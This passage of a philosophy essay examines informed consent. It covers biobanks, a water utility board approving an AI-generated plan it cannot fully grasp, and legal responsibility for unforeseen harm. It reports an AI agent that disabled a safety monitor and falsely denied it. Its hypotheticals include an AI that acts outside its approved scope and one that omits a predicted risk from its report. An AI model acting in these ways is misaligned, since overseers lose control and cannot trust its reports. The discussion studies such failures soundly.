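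Dougherty's position has mixed implications for biobanks. The bodily risk ends once the nurse has taken the blood, and a biobank can give a rough idea of how likely a leak of personal data is and how much harm it might do. But a donor may also object to a study itself. Most donors wouldn't mind research on ancient migration, while some of the Havasupai found it offensive. A biobank that called the risk of such offense small would be wrong about those Havasupai, even if it was right about most donors. The size of this harm depends on its nature and on the donor's values, so donors can't judge it until they know what kinds of study are possible.

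Several safeguards can make up for some of this missing knowledge. Alexiou and colleagues say that biobanks should combine broad consent with measures to reduce risk and should keep informing donors. Reducing risk makes donors' ignorance less dangerous, and continuing information lets them object to studies they dislike. A biobank could also let donors exclude some kinds of research at the start, though they can exclude only the kinds they think of.

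Another approach, *dynamic consent*, gives donors more control by letting them change their preferences over time, but Alexiou and colleagues warn that constantly managing these choices can overwhelm and tire them. A donor who approves every request without reading it may know no more than one who gave broad consent years earlier.

Barnes and colleagues propose *demonstrated consent*, which would keep a permanent record of how researchers use each sample and let donors ask a chatbot about it. Alexiou and colleagues point out that the chatbot may give false answers, and that a record nobody can alter may conflict with the European right to have personal data erased. They also ask what happens to donors who never use the system. If those donors stay under broad consent, only donors who check the record benefit from it.

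Even with these safeguards, a donor may know very little about the studies they are permitting. But a biobank, unlike the medic, can usually ask again. If it has reason to think some donors would object to a new study, it can contact them before the study begins, and the permission they gave earlier for unspecified research is a poor reason not to.

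## Which account could give authority to approval of a superhuman AI plan

A biobank can go back to its donors before each new study, but some permissions have to cover everything from the start. Imagine a water utility that serves 400,000 people and runs its pumps, valves and chlorine dosing on an aging control system. The utility hires a contractor, whose AI produces a plan to replace the whole system. The utility's nine board members have to accept or reject the plan.

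The short proposal they receive would let the contractor spend up to $60 million, rewrite the software on the utility's controllers, install new equipment, and operate pumps and valves during tests. The old system will stay connected for 90 days after the switch so the utility can go back to it. The AI estimates a 2 percent chance of a serious outage during the work, meaning one in which at least 10,000 homes lose safe water for more than a day.

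The plan has 40,000 steps. The utility's engineers understand almost every step on its own, and 200 engineers could read the whole plan if each read 200 steps. But there are about 800 million pairs of steps, and nobody can work out which pairs affect each other. It is a *superhuman plan*, meaning that an AI made it and the people asked to approve it cannot work out or fully grasp its consequences.

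The board consents on the utility's behalf, and the contractor receives that consent. Without it, the contractor would wrong the utility by altering its equipment. The board's approval has authority if it releases the contractor from the duty not to alter the equipment.

### What each account would need

On Faden and Beauchamp's account, the board must substantially understand the plan, including its foreseeable consequences. This requirement depends on whose predictions count. If the board had to grasp everything the AI can predict, nobody could ever authorize a superhuman plan. If it had to grasp only what its own engineers can predict, the requirement would become easier to meet as plans became harder to follow, which can't be right.

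Faden and Beauchamp let a patient authorize a physician to make all the treatment decisions. The board could likewise authorize the contractor to carry out whatever its AI devises within the stated limits. But a patient who does this knows roughly what surgeons do and that operations sometimes go wrong. Nobody has that kind of common knowledge about a new AI. The board would have to learn how the AI's earlier plans turned out, and what went wrong when they failed, before it could autonomously authorize the contractor to proceed. Even then, it could not autonomously authorize the plan itself.

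Miller and Wertheimer would ask whether the contractor has treated the board fairly. The contractor knows that the board doesn't understand the plan, cannot explain it to them, and is asking for permission to do something that could cause serious harm. Their comparison with restaurants suggests relying on an inspector, but no inspector understands this plan the way a health inspector understands kitchens. An inspector could still test a copy of the system without following the 40,000 steps, by cutting its power, feeding it false sensor readings and timing the return to the old controls. A contractor who refused such tests would not be treating the board fairly.

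The minimal understanding view seems the easiest to satisfy. Millum and Bromwich describe a volunteer, Miguel, who receives an experimental vaccine in a trial run solely to discover new facts about it. If Miguel can consent, the number of steps the board hasn't read doesn't alone prevent it from consenting. The board has to know that it is giving permission, that it can refuse, and that it is permitting a rebuild of the control system using the listed powers.

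But suppose that one step shuts off a hospital's water for eleven minutes at three in the morning to reset a valve. The words "operate pumps and valves during tests" cover this step, but the board assumed that nobody would be depending on the valves under test, and the contractor has never noticed the step. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the board has not permitted the contractor to shut off the hospital's water, since neither side had that in mind. The contractor therefore needs a way to find the steps that the board would not recognize as part of the job. Finding them is easier than predicting how the steps interact, since engineers or a separate program could flag every step that cuts off a customer.

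Millum and Bromwich also require disclosure, and the AI makes it harder to say what the contractor knows. Suppose the AI's working files mention a danger to an old water main, but no employee has opened them. The secretive researcher knew about the risk C that they hid, but the contractor doesn't know about the danger to the main, so on Bromwich and Millum's theory of control it withholds nothing unless it chose not to look. Dougherty's test is whether we can reasonably expect the contractor to find out, and we surely can, since it could have asked for a list of serious dangers. This test is better suited to a machine that produces more than its owner will ever read, because the contractor has no better excuse when its staff don't look.

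Dougherty also requires the board to understand the major risks, benefits and alternatives. Suppose the old system has a 1 percent chance of a serious outage each year, and the AI estimates 0.1 percent for the new one. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one serious outage is about 18 percent with the old system and about 4 percent with the plan, including the 2 percent during the work. A third option is for human engineers to replace only the worst parts, at a risk they can estimate themselves.

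A board member who couldn't describe a single step of the plan can understand this comparison. The figures let the board knowingly accept the risk of what it doesn't understand, which the refugee in No Shared Language could not do without such figures. Of the four accounts, Dougherty's most convincingly explains how the board's approval could have authority, because it requires the board to know the facts that matter most to the decision and lets it take responsibility for the rest. But this depends on the figures being roughly right.

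### Unexplainable plans and institutional safeguards

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI cannot be fully explained or predicted. According to *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2020), an accurate explanation of a very complex decision would be too complex for people to understand, and a simpler one would leave something out. *Unpredictability of AI* (2020) adds that if people could always predict what a smarter system would do, they would be as smart as it is.

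In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Yampolskiy said that people cannot consent to superintelligent AI because they can't understand what they would be consenting to, and that building it is therefore an unethical experiment on human subjects.

This argument is unconvincing against the utility's plan because it assumes that valid consent requires a complete explanation, which would also rule out Miguel's vaccine trial. Predicting what a system will do is also different from predicting the outcome. Someone who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. Similarly, the board might have good evidence that the water will keep running without knowing which valves will open. The argument is stronger against an AI with no spending cap, no list of powers and no way to reverse course, because nobody can then say what range of outcomes people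 are being asked to accept.

Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, discusses AI products that can change how they operate after people agree to use them. When people click "agree", they cannot know what future changes they are agreeing to, which Steinberg calls *radical ignorance*. But radical ignorance also occurs outside AI, in settings where people do seem able to consent. Steinberg explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect people's autonomy in the right ways.

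People who marry, for example, don't know what the next forty years will be like, but the law allows divorce and forbids violence between spouses. The utility's nearest equivalent to divorce is the 90-day rollback period. If the work finishes in May and a fault appears only when the pipes freeze, that period will have ended months earlier. A board that relies on being able to change its mind should insist on keeping the old system through at least one winter.

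Safeguards can change what the board is consenting to. A rebuild that the utility can undo is a different proposal from one it can't, and the board needs to know less about it because fewer of the possible consequences are permanent. One could object, as Taylor did to Miller and Wertheimer, that safeguards only make it reasonable to proceed and don't improve the consent itself. But if they change what is being consented to, even someone who accepts a demanding account of understanding has a reason to care about institutional safeguards.

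### Options that fit no human concept

The steps in the water plan are too numerous to follow, but each is ordinary engineering. A much more capable AI might have options that people have no concepts for. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this possibility through the invented memoirs of humans who serve ants. No human can give a direct example of an option that humans couldn't have imagined, so Conitzer uses options that ants couldn't have imagined. The chapter is about instructing superintelligent AI, but approving its plans raises the same difficulty.

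In one memoir, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans spear them. The ants could not understand what an anteater farm is, even if told. If they had somehow given permission to "kill anteaters", the minimal understanding view holds that it would not have covered the farms, since the ants had nothing of the kind in mind. That result is right, but it gives the ants little protection, because they cannot discover that the humans have exceeded the permission.

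Two of the other memoirs describe narrower permissions. In one, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognize. They can lead ants infected with a fungus away from the colony, but they may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In the other, the humans may do anything that leaves the ants' hills and surroundings alone, and they fill many planets with laboratories to protect the ants. The board's proposal combines the two methods, since the listed powers describe recognizable actions and the spending cap limits effects. If the AI had an option that fit no human concept, the contractor could not claim permission for it under the list, so the utility might miss out on something valuable, as the ants missed out on the antifungal.

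In the last memoir, the humans no longer need the ants' permission. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want in such matters, because ants that could understand them would no longer be the same creatures. The Council's finding is also not consent, because it is only a prediction of what the ants would permit, made by the humans who want to act. The contractor likewise cannot replace the board's vote by having the AI predict it, just as Cameron's friend could not replace Cameron's answer by reading Cameron's diary.

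How soon this matters depends on how far AI surpasses people. Conitzer sees little reason to be confident that AI will end up only somewhat smarter than humans, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer finds it more realistic that some AI will be vastly better than people in certain respects, such as engineering, but understand less in others. The AI that planned the utility's rebuild fits that description, and a list of powers in ordinary language is a sensible limit for such a system.

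### Whether the board can trust the figures

Every account requires honest disclosure, and most of what the board knows about the plan comes from the AI that made it. Nobody can measure the risk of an outage by reading a plan. If the AI had instead designed a more efficient pump and exaggerated the savings, the utility's engineers could install one and measure the savings themselves.

AI systems sometimes give false accounts of what they have done. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an agent took out a safety monitor and afterward gave a false denial. Such behavior would be worse for the utility than an exaggerated write-up, because the board relies on monitoring to know when to return to the old system. One incident doesn't show how often AI systems mislead people about plans like the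 utility's, but it is reason enough not to treat the 2 percent figure as if it came from an independent engineer.

Suppose the true chance of a serious outage during the work is 20 percent, and the contractor passed on the lower figure in good faith. The board could complain that it never agreed to that risk, just as the volunteer in Jansen's transcription error case never agreed to a one-in-ten risk of nerve damage. The contractor would have an excuse but might not have valid permission. It would do better to present the figure as the AI's estimate and show how accurate the AI's earlier estimates were. If the board still approves, it knowingly accepts some risk that the estimate is wrong.

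The board can also ask how wrong the estimate would have to be to change its decision. If the chance of an outage during the work were 15 percent, the plan's twenty-year risk would still be slightly lower than the old system's, at about 17 percent against 18. At 20 percent, the plan would be worse. So the board only needs to establish that the chance is no higher than 15 percent, not that it is 2 percent.

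This makes an independent check much more practical. The contractor would need about 150 comparable installations without a serious outage to rule out a failure rate above 2 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only 19 to rule out a rate above 15 percent. Some of these could be realistic simulations, provided the AI that wrote the plan didn't also write the simulator.

The promised benefit is harder to check. Confirming an annual risk of 0.1 percent in the same way would take about 3,000 years of trouble-free operation, combined across all the installations. If the new system were no safer than the old one, the plan would leave the utility slightly worse off even if the AI was right about the installation. A board that questions only the risks of the work therefore neglects the promised benefit, which is less certain.

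### The customers

Even a perfectly informed board can waive only the utility's rights. It can let the contractor alter the utility's pumps, but it can't waive a customer's right not to drink contaminated water. All four accounts explain how a person releases someone from a duty owed to that person, and none of them gives the board the power to release the contractor from its duties to 400,000 other people.

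On any theory of consent that requires a shared understanding of what is being permitted, opening a water account is not enough to authorize an AI to rebuild the controls. Few of the customers can have thought they were agreeing to that when they opened their accounts. They also needed water and had nobody else to buy it from.

The utility does not need every customer's consent for everything that might affect the supply. It replaces mains and services pumps without asking, though each job carries some risk. People may impose reasonable risks on others without permission, as drivers do. If the figures are right, the plan greatly reduces the customers' total risk, which is a strong reason in its favor. But that reason is based on their interests, and the board shouldn't present it as their consent.

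A plan that is good for customers on average can also be bad for some of them. A customer on home dialysis needs a lot of clean water several times a week, so an outage that inconveniences a neighbor could endanger them. The utility could tell such customers when the switch will happen and arrange treatment elsewhere. They still would not have a veto, but they would have time to protect themselves, as the hazardous waste officials' sign gave pedestrians a chance to stay away.

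A public regulator can give the plan a different kind of authority. If the law empowers a regulator to decide what risks a water company may take, its decision can bind customers who disagree, as other laws do. This authority depends on whether the regulator acted within its powers, heard the people affected and had good evidence, rather than on each customer's understanding. Because the regulator needs good evidence, an unreliable estimate from the AI would weaken its decision as well as the board's.

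### Authority before the act and approval afterward

Agency law has long addressed how much people must know about what others do on their behalf. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard American summary, an agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act as they do. A homeowner can tell an agent to sell the house for at least $400,000 without knowing who will buy it or how the agent will find them. The authority also covers anything necessary or incidental to the task.

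*Ratification* is approval after the fact. If the agent sells the house for $350,000 without permission, the owner can ratify the sale and is then bound as if they had authorized it. But the owner is generally not bound if they ratified without knowing the material facts, such as that the buyer was the agent's brother.

So the law requires more knowledge to ratify an act than to authorize it in advance. This makes sense because someone who gives authority in advance can set limits, ask for reports and withdraw the authority before anything happens. Someone who ratifies an act has to accept it as it is, so knowing the facts is their main protection. If the contractor asks in advance, the board can rely heavily on the limits it sets. If the AI has already spent $75 million and the contractor asks the board to approve the extra $15 million, the board should learn what the money paid for and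 what the AI changed.

With a superhuman plan, there may be nobody who can supply all those facts. Under the *Restatement*, a principal who ratifies knowing that they lack some of the facts can still be bound, because they chose to take that risk. This rule closely resembles Dougherty's Assumed Risk Principle. It would let the board approve the overspending without a full explanation, but only if the board realized that the explanation was incomplete. A summary that made the changes look simpler than they were would keep the board from realizing this.

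The comparison with agents is imperfect. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not an agent, so the board's authority goes to the contractor. The contractor must then reasonably believe that it is doing what the board wants, but it can't believe this about each of 40,000 steps it hasn't understood. At best it can believe that the steps will stay within the limits, and only if it has tested whether they do. Agency law is also mainly about who is legally bound, so it can't settle whether the board has been wronged.

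### Rules for overseeing AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in supplying water, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, and disregard its output or stop it. They should also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

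Article 14 requires knowledge of the system more than of any particular plan. An operator who knows that the AI's forecasts are poor in freezing weather, and who can switch it off, could meet the standard without following any chain of steps. The board would need similar knowledge to hand the decision over knowingly. But Article 14 concerns control of a system in use and doesn't make anyone's approval valid. It might not apply to the utility's AI if the AI only designed the new controls and didn't help run them.

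It also does not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, including water supply, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that other safety laws regulate.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, required an AI acting for a user to have a "mutually understood scope of autonomy". The scope had to specify which subsidiary goals the AI could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, and when it had to stop and ask. It also had to include a time limit, after which the AI would stop until someone confirmed a new scope. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare this to a consultant working under a scope of work agreed with a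 client.

The scope closely resembles the permission that the minimal understanding view describes, since the parties share an understanding of the limits rather than of every step. Under the 2025 text, the AI could not exceed those limits even when doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest. So if the utility's AI found a cheaper design that needed a power the board had not listed, it would have to ask for that power.

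OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and honesty includes being truthful about what it is uncertain of. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. Under the new version, the model should help people reflect but not treat its prediction of what they might decide as "a decision the user has already made", which rules out the Council's method of obtaining permission from the ants.

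The instruction to control and communicate side effects used to be a root-level rule, which users could not override, but is now a user-level rule, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets this change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A user may reasonably accept side effects that fall on the user, such as extra cost. But the 2025 version also included an instruction to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to non-users, and a user has no right to waive that protection on their behalf. If the contractor told the AI not to worry about brief interruptions, the utility's customers could lose water without having had a say in that instruction. Other rules against serious harm remain, but an eleven-minute interruption might not be serious enough to trigger them.

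OpenAI also wants its models to follow these rules, but Constantin notes that OpenAI admits they do not fully do so yet. The contractor would therefore need to enforce the board's limits outside the AI, for example with a payment system that rejects any order above the cap and valves that the AI physically cannot close.

It would also need to make few new requests. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. Nine board members who received a hundred requests a week would soon sign them the way Ellen signed her form. If the contractor asked only when a step went beyond a listed power, raised the estimated risk or shortened the rollback period, the board might get three requests a year and could spend an afternoon on each.

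## Who is responsible when unforeseen effects follow

Suppose the water utility's board spends an afternoon reviewing the contractor's plan and approves it, and three weeks into the work an old main bursts. If the utility complains, the contractor will point to the board's vote. The strength of that defense depends on whether the board, in approving the plan, also accepted responsibility for damage it did not foresee.

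When a homeowner lets a neighbor cut down a dead tree, the owner's consent makes it permissible for the neighbor to enter the yard and saw through the trunk. It might also remove the owner's grounds for complaint if the tree lands on the owner's shed. If the tree lands on a stranger's car, the owner might be answerable for having consented, and so have to explain what happened and perhaps pay for the damage.

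Permitting the work settles neither of these other matters. If the neighbor was looking at a phone while sawing, the owner can complain about the shed despite having allowed the neighbor to cut down the tree. If the neighbor warned that the tree would probably hit the shed and the owner said to go ahead, the owner has no complaint about the shed, but hasn't agreed to take responsibility for the car. The owner might have to pay the stranger and still have a valid complaint against the careless neighbor.

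### Authorizing and taking responsibility

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp hold that whoever authorizes something generally either bears all the responsibility for the consequences or shares it with the person who acts, provided that person acts responsibly and without negligence. They also think that to give informed consent, people must understand that they are taking on responsibility.

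The claim that consenting to something means taking responsibility for its effects fits people who commission a job. A landlord who hires a crew to knock down a wall can't say that only the crew is responsible for the missing wall. The claim fits patients less well. Suppose a woman agrees to a knee operation, the surgeon does everything right, and she is left with a limp. We might say that she took a chance and has no complaint against the surgeon. But it would be odd to call her responsible for her limp, since she owes nobody an explanation. When the harm falls only on the person who consented, taking responsibility for it seems to mean little more than having no complaint.

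Many patients probably also assume that responsibility rests with the doctor. If Faden and Beauchamp are right, a patient who believes this has not given informed consent, even if she could recite every risk of the operation. That is hard to accept, so it seems better to treat responsibility as something people often take on when they authorize an act, rather than as part of authorizing itself.

### Answering for what nobody could foresee

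Whether people can assume responsibility for what they couldn't foresee depends on the kind of responsibility. Nobody can become blameworthy, just by agreeing to it, for something they had no way of knowing about. A board member who asked sensible questions is not at fault for a defect that no engineer could have predicted, whatever the board signed.

But people can agree to bear a loss they can't foresee. An insurer that covers a house against fire has to pay even if the fire starts in a way nobody has ever heard of. The arrangement is fair because the insurer knows roughly how often houses burn and the most it will have to pay. Dougherty thinks this kind of knowledge, of a loss's likely size but not its cause, can be enough for a person to assume a risk. Someone who accepts "all consequences" of an unfamiliar procedure is more like an insurer that covers a building it has never seen, with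 no limit on the payout.

Assuming a risk in Dougherty's sense removes a complaint. It doesn't make the person answerable to anyone else who gets hurt.

The waiver accounts separate permission from responsibility more sharply. On Manson and O'Neill's view, the knee patient releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut her, but not from the duty to cut carefully, to use clean instruments, or to know how to do the operation. Millum and Bromwich, who also treat consent as a waiver, can say the same. So on these accounts the woman with the limp bears her loss because the surgeon violated no duty to her, not because she took it on.

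The patient could also release the surgeon from the duty of care, but that would be a separate waiver with its own terms. *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (Simons 2002) gives the example of someone who joins a private health club and signs away the right to sue. The waiver can be valid even if the member didn't know about the specific danger that later injures her.

The law limits such waivers. Simons reports that American courts are less willing to enforce them for services such as medical care, or when they would protect someone who acted recklessly. Under the United Kingdom's *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977* (1977), a business can't use a contract term or notice to escape liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes. For other losses, such a term has to be reasonable. The Act adds that agreeing to the term, or knowing about it, does not in itself show that a person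 voluntarily accepted the risk. (Separate legislation now covers consumer contracts.)

### What it takes to accept a risk in law

Even without a contract, a person can lose the right to sue by choosing to face a known danger. American lawyers call this *assumption of risk*, and Simons describes how courts gradually made it harder to prove. In a Massachusetts case from 1900, a worker told his employer that hatchets might fall from the racks where he worked. The employer told him to use the racks or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and the court held that he had accepted the risk. Some early decisions even barred claims by people who hadn't known of the danger but should have. Later courts required the person to know about the specific risk and to have a real choice.

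The American Law Institute included this stricter test in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965). In one of its examples, someone recklessly sets off fireworks in a public place. One bystander knows the danger and comes closer to enjoy the show. Another doesn't notice the danger but would have noticed it with reasonable care. A rocket goes off at the wrong angle and injures both. Only the bystander who failed to notice the danger can recover damages.

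So a person who didn't know about a risk, even through carelessness, can still have a claim. A surgeon who operated badly on Ellen couldn't argue that she had accepted a risk described on a form she never read. Many American courts would instead reduce her compensation if they found that she had been careless too. The Institute's next *Restatement*, published in 2000, drops assumption of risk as a separate defense.

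Simons thinks the defense still makes sense when the injured person actually wanted the dangerous option, like a passenger who urges the driver to speed. He thinks it also makes sense when the injured person insisted on dealing with someone who could have refused, like a stranded motorist who asks a drunk driver for a ride. The utility's board would be in the passenger's position if it went against the contractor's advice and dropped the 90-day rollback period to save money, and a fault then appeared that the old system would have contained.

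Simons also discusses a 1929 case that shows two ways to explain why an injured person must bear his own loss. The Flopper, a ride at Coney Island, was a moving belt on which people tried to keep their balance. A man who had watched others tumble got on, fell, and broke his kneecap. He sued and lost. One explanation, which resembles Faden and Beauchamp's view, is that he knowingly accepted the risk of falling. Another, which resembles the waiver accounts, is that the operator did nothing wrong by offering a bumpy ride to people who wanted one. Neither explanation holds if the operator skimped on padding and the rider didn't know, because then the operator was negligent and the rider hadn't accepted the danger of a hard landing.

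In the 1971 English case *Nettleship v Weston*, a learner driver injured her instructor, who knew she lacked skill. Lord Denning said that neither knowing about a risk nor being willing to run it is enough to defeat a claim, because the injured person must have agreed to give up any claim for negligence. *Rethinking Risk-Taking*, an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, counts more than 70 reported cases in ten years that raised the defense of consent to risk, and notes that it rarely succeeds.

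The defense is especially weak when the defendant didn't know about the danger either. In *White Lion Hotel v James* (2021), a guest had died after falling from a hotel window, and the hotel argued that he had willingly accepted the risk. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. According to Kennedys' *‘Risky business’*, the court said that the hotel hadn't appreciated the danger before the accident, so it would be a "considerable step" to find that the guest understood it better. By the same reasoning, a contractor that never noticed a danger to the water main could hardly claim that the board had accepted it. The contractor would need a contract that said who pays for unexpected damage.

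### The surgeon who didn't mention the risk

Carole Chester, a travel journalist with years of back pain, saw the neurosurgeon Fari Afshar on a Friday in November 1994. She had heard horror stories about back surgery and asked about the risks. He replied that he hadn't crippled anybody yet. He didn't tell her that the operation carried a 1 to 2 percent risk of serious nerve damage, however well he performed it. He operated with proper care the following Monday, and she woke up partly paralyzed.

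Chester said that if Afshar had warned her, she would have put off the operation and asked for a second and perhaps a third opinion, but she didn't claim that she would never have had it. This honesty made her case much harder, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the negligence caused the injury, and the risk would have been the same on another day.

Among a hundred patients like Chester, all of whom would postpone the operation for a month if warned and then go ahead, one or two would probably suffer nerve damage whether or not anyone warned them. Warnings wouldn't reduce the number of injuries, but they would probably change which patients are injured. Each patient injured without a warning could therefore truthfully say that a warning would almost certainly have spared her.

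In *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled three to two for Chester. Lord Hoffmann and Lord Bingham dissented. Lord Hoffmann thought the question was whether Chester, if warned, would have avoided or reduced the risk. He compared her to a gambler who says he would have come back next week if the casino had told him the odds of a number coming up at roulette. Lord Bingham agreed that she had an important right to a warning, but thought the law shouldn't award potentially very large damages without proof that violating the right had left her worse off.

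Lord Hope, in the majority, accepted that Afshar's silence hadn't increased the risk, but said that the duty to warn exists to protect a patient's choice of whether, when and by whom to be operated on. He reasoned that if only patients who would never have agreed to the operation could sue, the duty would be useless to those who find the decision hard, and the law would penalize honest people like Chester. Lord Walker added that she had suffered the very injury that Afshar should have warned her about, whereas an injury from lightning striking the operating theater would have been a coincidence.

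The judges also discussed two academic explanations of why a doctor who doesn't warn of a risk should pay damages. Tony Honoré argued that the doctor causes the injury by operating, and so bears moral responsibility for it. Lord Hoffmann answered that this would make doctors pay even when they had warned the patient, and would excuse a doctor who gave no warning but left the operation to a colleague. Marc Stauch suggested that the law should treat a doctor who doesn't mention a risk as having taken it on, as if the doctor had promised it wouldn't happen.

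Stauch's explanation is better because it accounts for the difference a warning makes. A patient who is told of a 1 percent risk and goes ahead bears that risk if the surgeon operates carefully, but if the surgeon says nothing, the surgeon bears it. Afshar had not told Chester of the risk, so he could not pass it on to her.

It is less clear that the doctor should pay for the whole injury. Lord Hoffmann could see a case for a modest sum to recognize that a doctor had ignored a patient's right to choose, though he thought lawsuits were too expensive a way to provide it. A patient disabled for three years would then receive the same amount as one disabled for three days, which fits the idea that the wrong lies in taking away the choice.

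### How later courts have used the case

Judges have since applied *Chester* narrowly. Austin (2021), in *Correia, Diamond and the Chester Exception*, reports that the Court of Appeal refused in 2017 to award damages for loss of autonomy alone. In the same year it said that patients who rely on *Chester* must provide evidence that they would at least have delayed the treatment. In 2018 Lord Justice Leggatt called *Chester* problematic, partly because the patient had not said that she would never accept the risk. He suggested that the Supreme Court might reconsider the decision.

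Courts therefore have to guess what patients would have done. Austin describes a woman named Diamond, who had a hernia repaired with mesh. Her surgeon did not tell her that mesh could complicate a pregnancy or that he could use stitches instead. She said she would have chosen stitches. The trial judge believed she was sincere but found that she would have agreed to the mesh, because stitches had a 50 percent chance of failing within two years and choosing them would have been irrational. Austin objects that patients have a right to refuse treatment for irrational reasons. Taylor's view of consent also depends on what a person would have done, so it faces the same difficulty.

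*Chester* still matters, though. Leitch (2024), in *Extracting Informed Consent*, describes a patient whose dentist removed a wisdom tooth with reasonable skill but damaged a nerve. The consent form she signed listed this risk, but the judge held that the dentist should have gone through the form with her and discussed the risks that mattered to her. He found that she would have chosen a different procedure, so she won under the ordinary rules, but he said she would also have won under *Chester*. An English surgeon who merely handed Ellen a form would be in a weak position if one of the listed risks occurred.

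The judge in that case also endorsed an Australian rule that patients who were not told of several risks can recover damages only if knowing about the risk that caused their injury would have led them to refuse or delay treatment. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient about a risk of infection, which she accepts, but hides a risk of blindness that would have made her refuse. She gets an infection. On Dougherty's view her consent was invalid, because she agreed only because the surgeon hid the risk of blindness. Yet under the Australian rule she probably can't recover damages for the infection. So a surgeon who lacks valid consent doesn't always have to pay for the resulting injury, and a careless surgeon can have to pay despite having valid consent.

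### Four ways the water plan could go wrong

We can apply the accounts of consent to the utility, assuming first that only the utility loses anything and that its contract with the contractor doesn't mention unexpected damage.

In one outcome, the new pumping pattern causes a vibration that cracks an old main, and the utility spends $3 million replacing it. No test or forecast by a human or an AI would have revealed the problem. In another, the AI predicted the crack but left that prediction out of the proposal, and nobody at the contractor opened the files that mentioned it.

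In a third outcome, the AI reported a 5 percent chance of about $3 million in damage to the pipes, but could not explain the cause in terms any engineer could follow. The board approved the plan knowing this. In the last, the AI rewrote the utility's billing software to free up space on the network, and two months of meter readings disappeared. The board had permitted changes only to the software that runs the pumps and valves.

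The table shows who would bear the loss.

| Account | Nobody foresaw the harm | The AI foresaw it and left it out | The board knew only its size | The step was outside the approved scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | Utility, if the board knowingly handed over the decision | Contractor | Utility, if the board knowingly handed over the decision | Contractor |
| Miller and Wertheimer | Utility, if the contractor ran fair tests and warned of unknown faults | Contractor, if a fair check would have found it | Utility, if the contractor presented the figure fairly | Contractor |
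| Manson and O'Neill | Utility | Contractor | Utility, if the size was all the board needed to decide | Contractor |
| Millum and Bromwich | Utility | Contractor, for carelessness | Utility | Contractor |
| Dougherty | Utility, if the board knew there might be unknown faults | Contractor | Utility | Contractor |

None of the accounts was meant to allocate losses, so some of these verdicts depend on the further assumption that a careful contractor with valid permission doesn't have to pay. The accounts agree more than one might expect, but for different reasons. When nobody foresaw the harm, Faden and Beauchamp can say that the utility took on responsibility for it, whereas on Manson and O'Neill's account the contractor did nothing wrong.

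Responsibility also depends on the conditions in the table. If the board didn't understand enough to authorize the contractor, then on Faden and Beauchamp's account the contractor altered the utility's equipment without permission, and it is natural to make the contractor pay for the main, however careful it was. A demanding standard of understanding therefore works a little like insurance, moving more unforeseen losses from the person who consents to the other side.

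The accounts disagree most about the omitted forecast. The board's consent is invalid on Dougherty's view, but may be valid on Millum and Bromwich's if the contractor merely neglected to open the files. Even if the consent is valid, the utility could complain that the contractor was careless. The contractor pays either way, and no special rule like the one in *Chester* is needed, because the utility could have replaced the main before the work began if the board had heard about the danger.

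Suppose the AI recorded its forecast in a form that no reasonable search would have found, so the contractor didn't know about it and wasn't careless. Miller and Wertheimer would probably say that the contractor treated the board fairly and that the utility bears the loss. Stauch's idea is more attractive. The contractor used the AI to decide which risks to put in the proposal, so it should bear the serious risks that the AI predicted but left out, as if it had promised that they wouldn't occur. This rule avoids having to decide whether the contractor "knew" what its AI had predicted. But contractors might respond by having the AI list thousands of trivial dangers, so they would still need to say clearly which ones are serious.

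The harm that the board knew only by its size is the easier case because it is financial. The utility can judge a $3 million loss without knowing what will cause it. It would learn much less from being told there was a 5 percent chance of "a health problem", and the board couldn't accept that risk on its customers' behalf anyway.

Under all the accounts, the contractor must pay for the lost meter readings, since nobody gave it permission to touch the billing software. But a contractor can depart from the plan and still act within its permission. Austin reports a case in which a patient, Correia, agreed to a three-stage operation on her foot and the surgeon negligently left out the third stage. The Court of Appeal held that this didn't change the basic nature of the procedure, so her consent still covered the two stages he performed. If the AI skipped a planned test, the utility could likewise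 complain that the work was poor, but not that the contractor had altered its pumps without permission.

### Harm to other people

If the cracked main floods a bakery next door, the contractor can't answer the baker's complaint by citing the board's approval, whichever account is right, because the baker hasn't agreed to anything. But Faden and Beauchamp's account implies that the utility shares responsibility for the flood, because its board authorized the work. The waiver accounts don't imply this, because they explain how the utility gave up a right of its own, and giving up a right doesn't normally make a person answerable to strangers.

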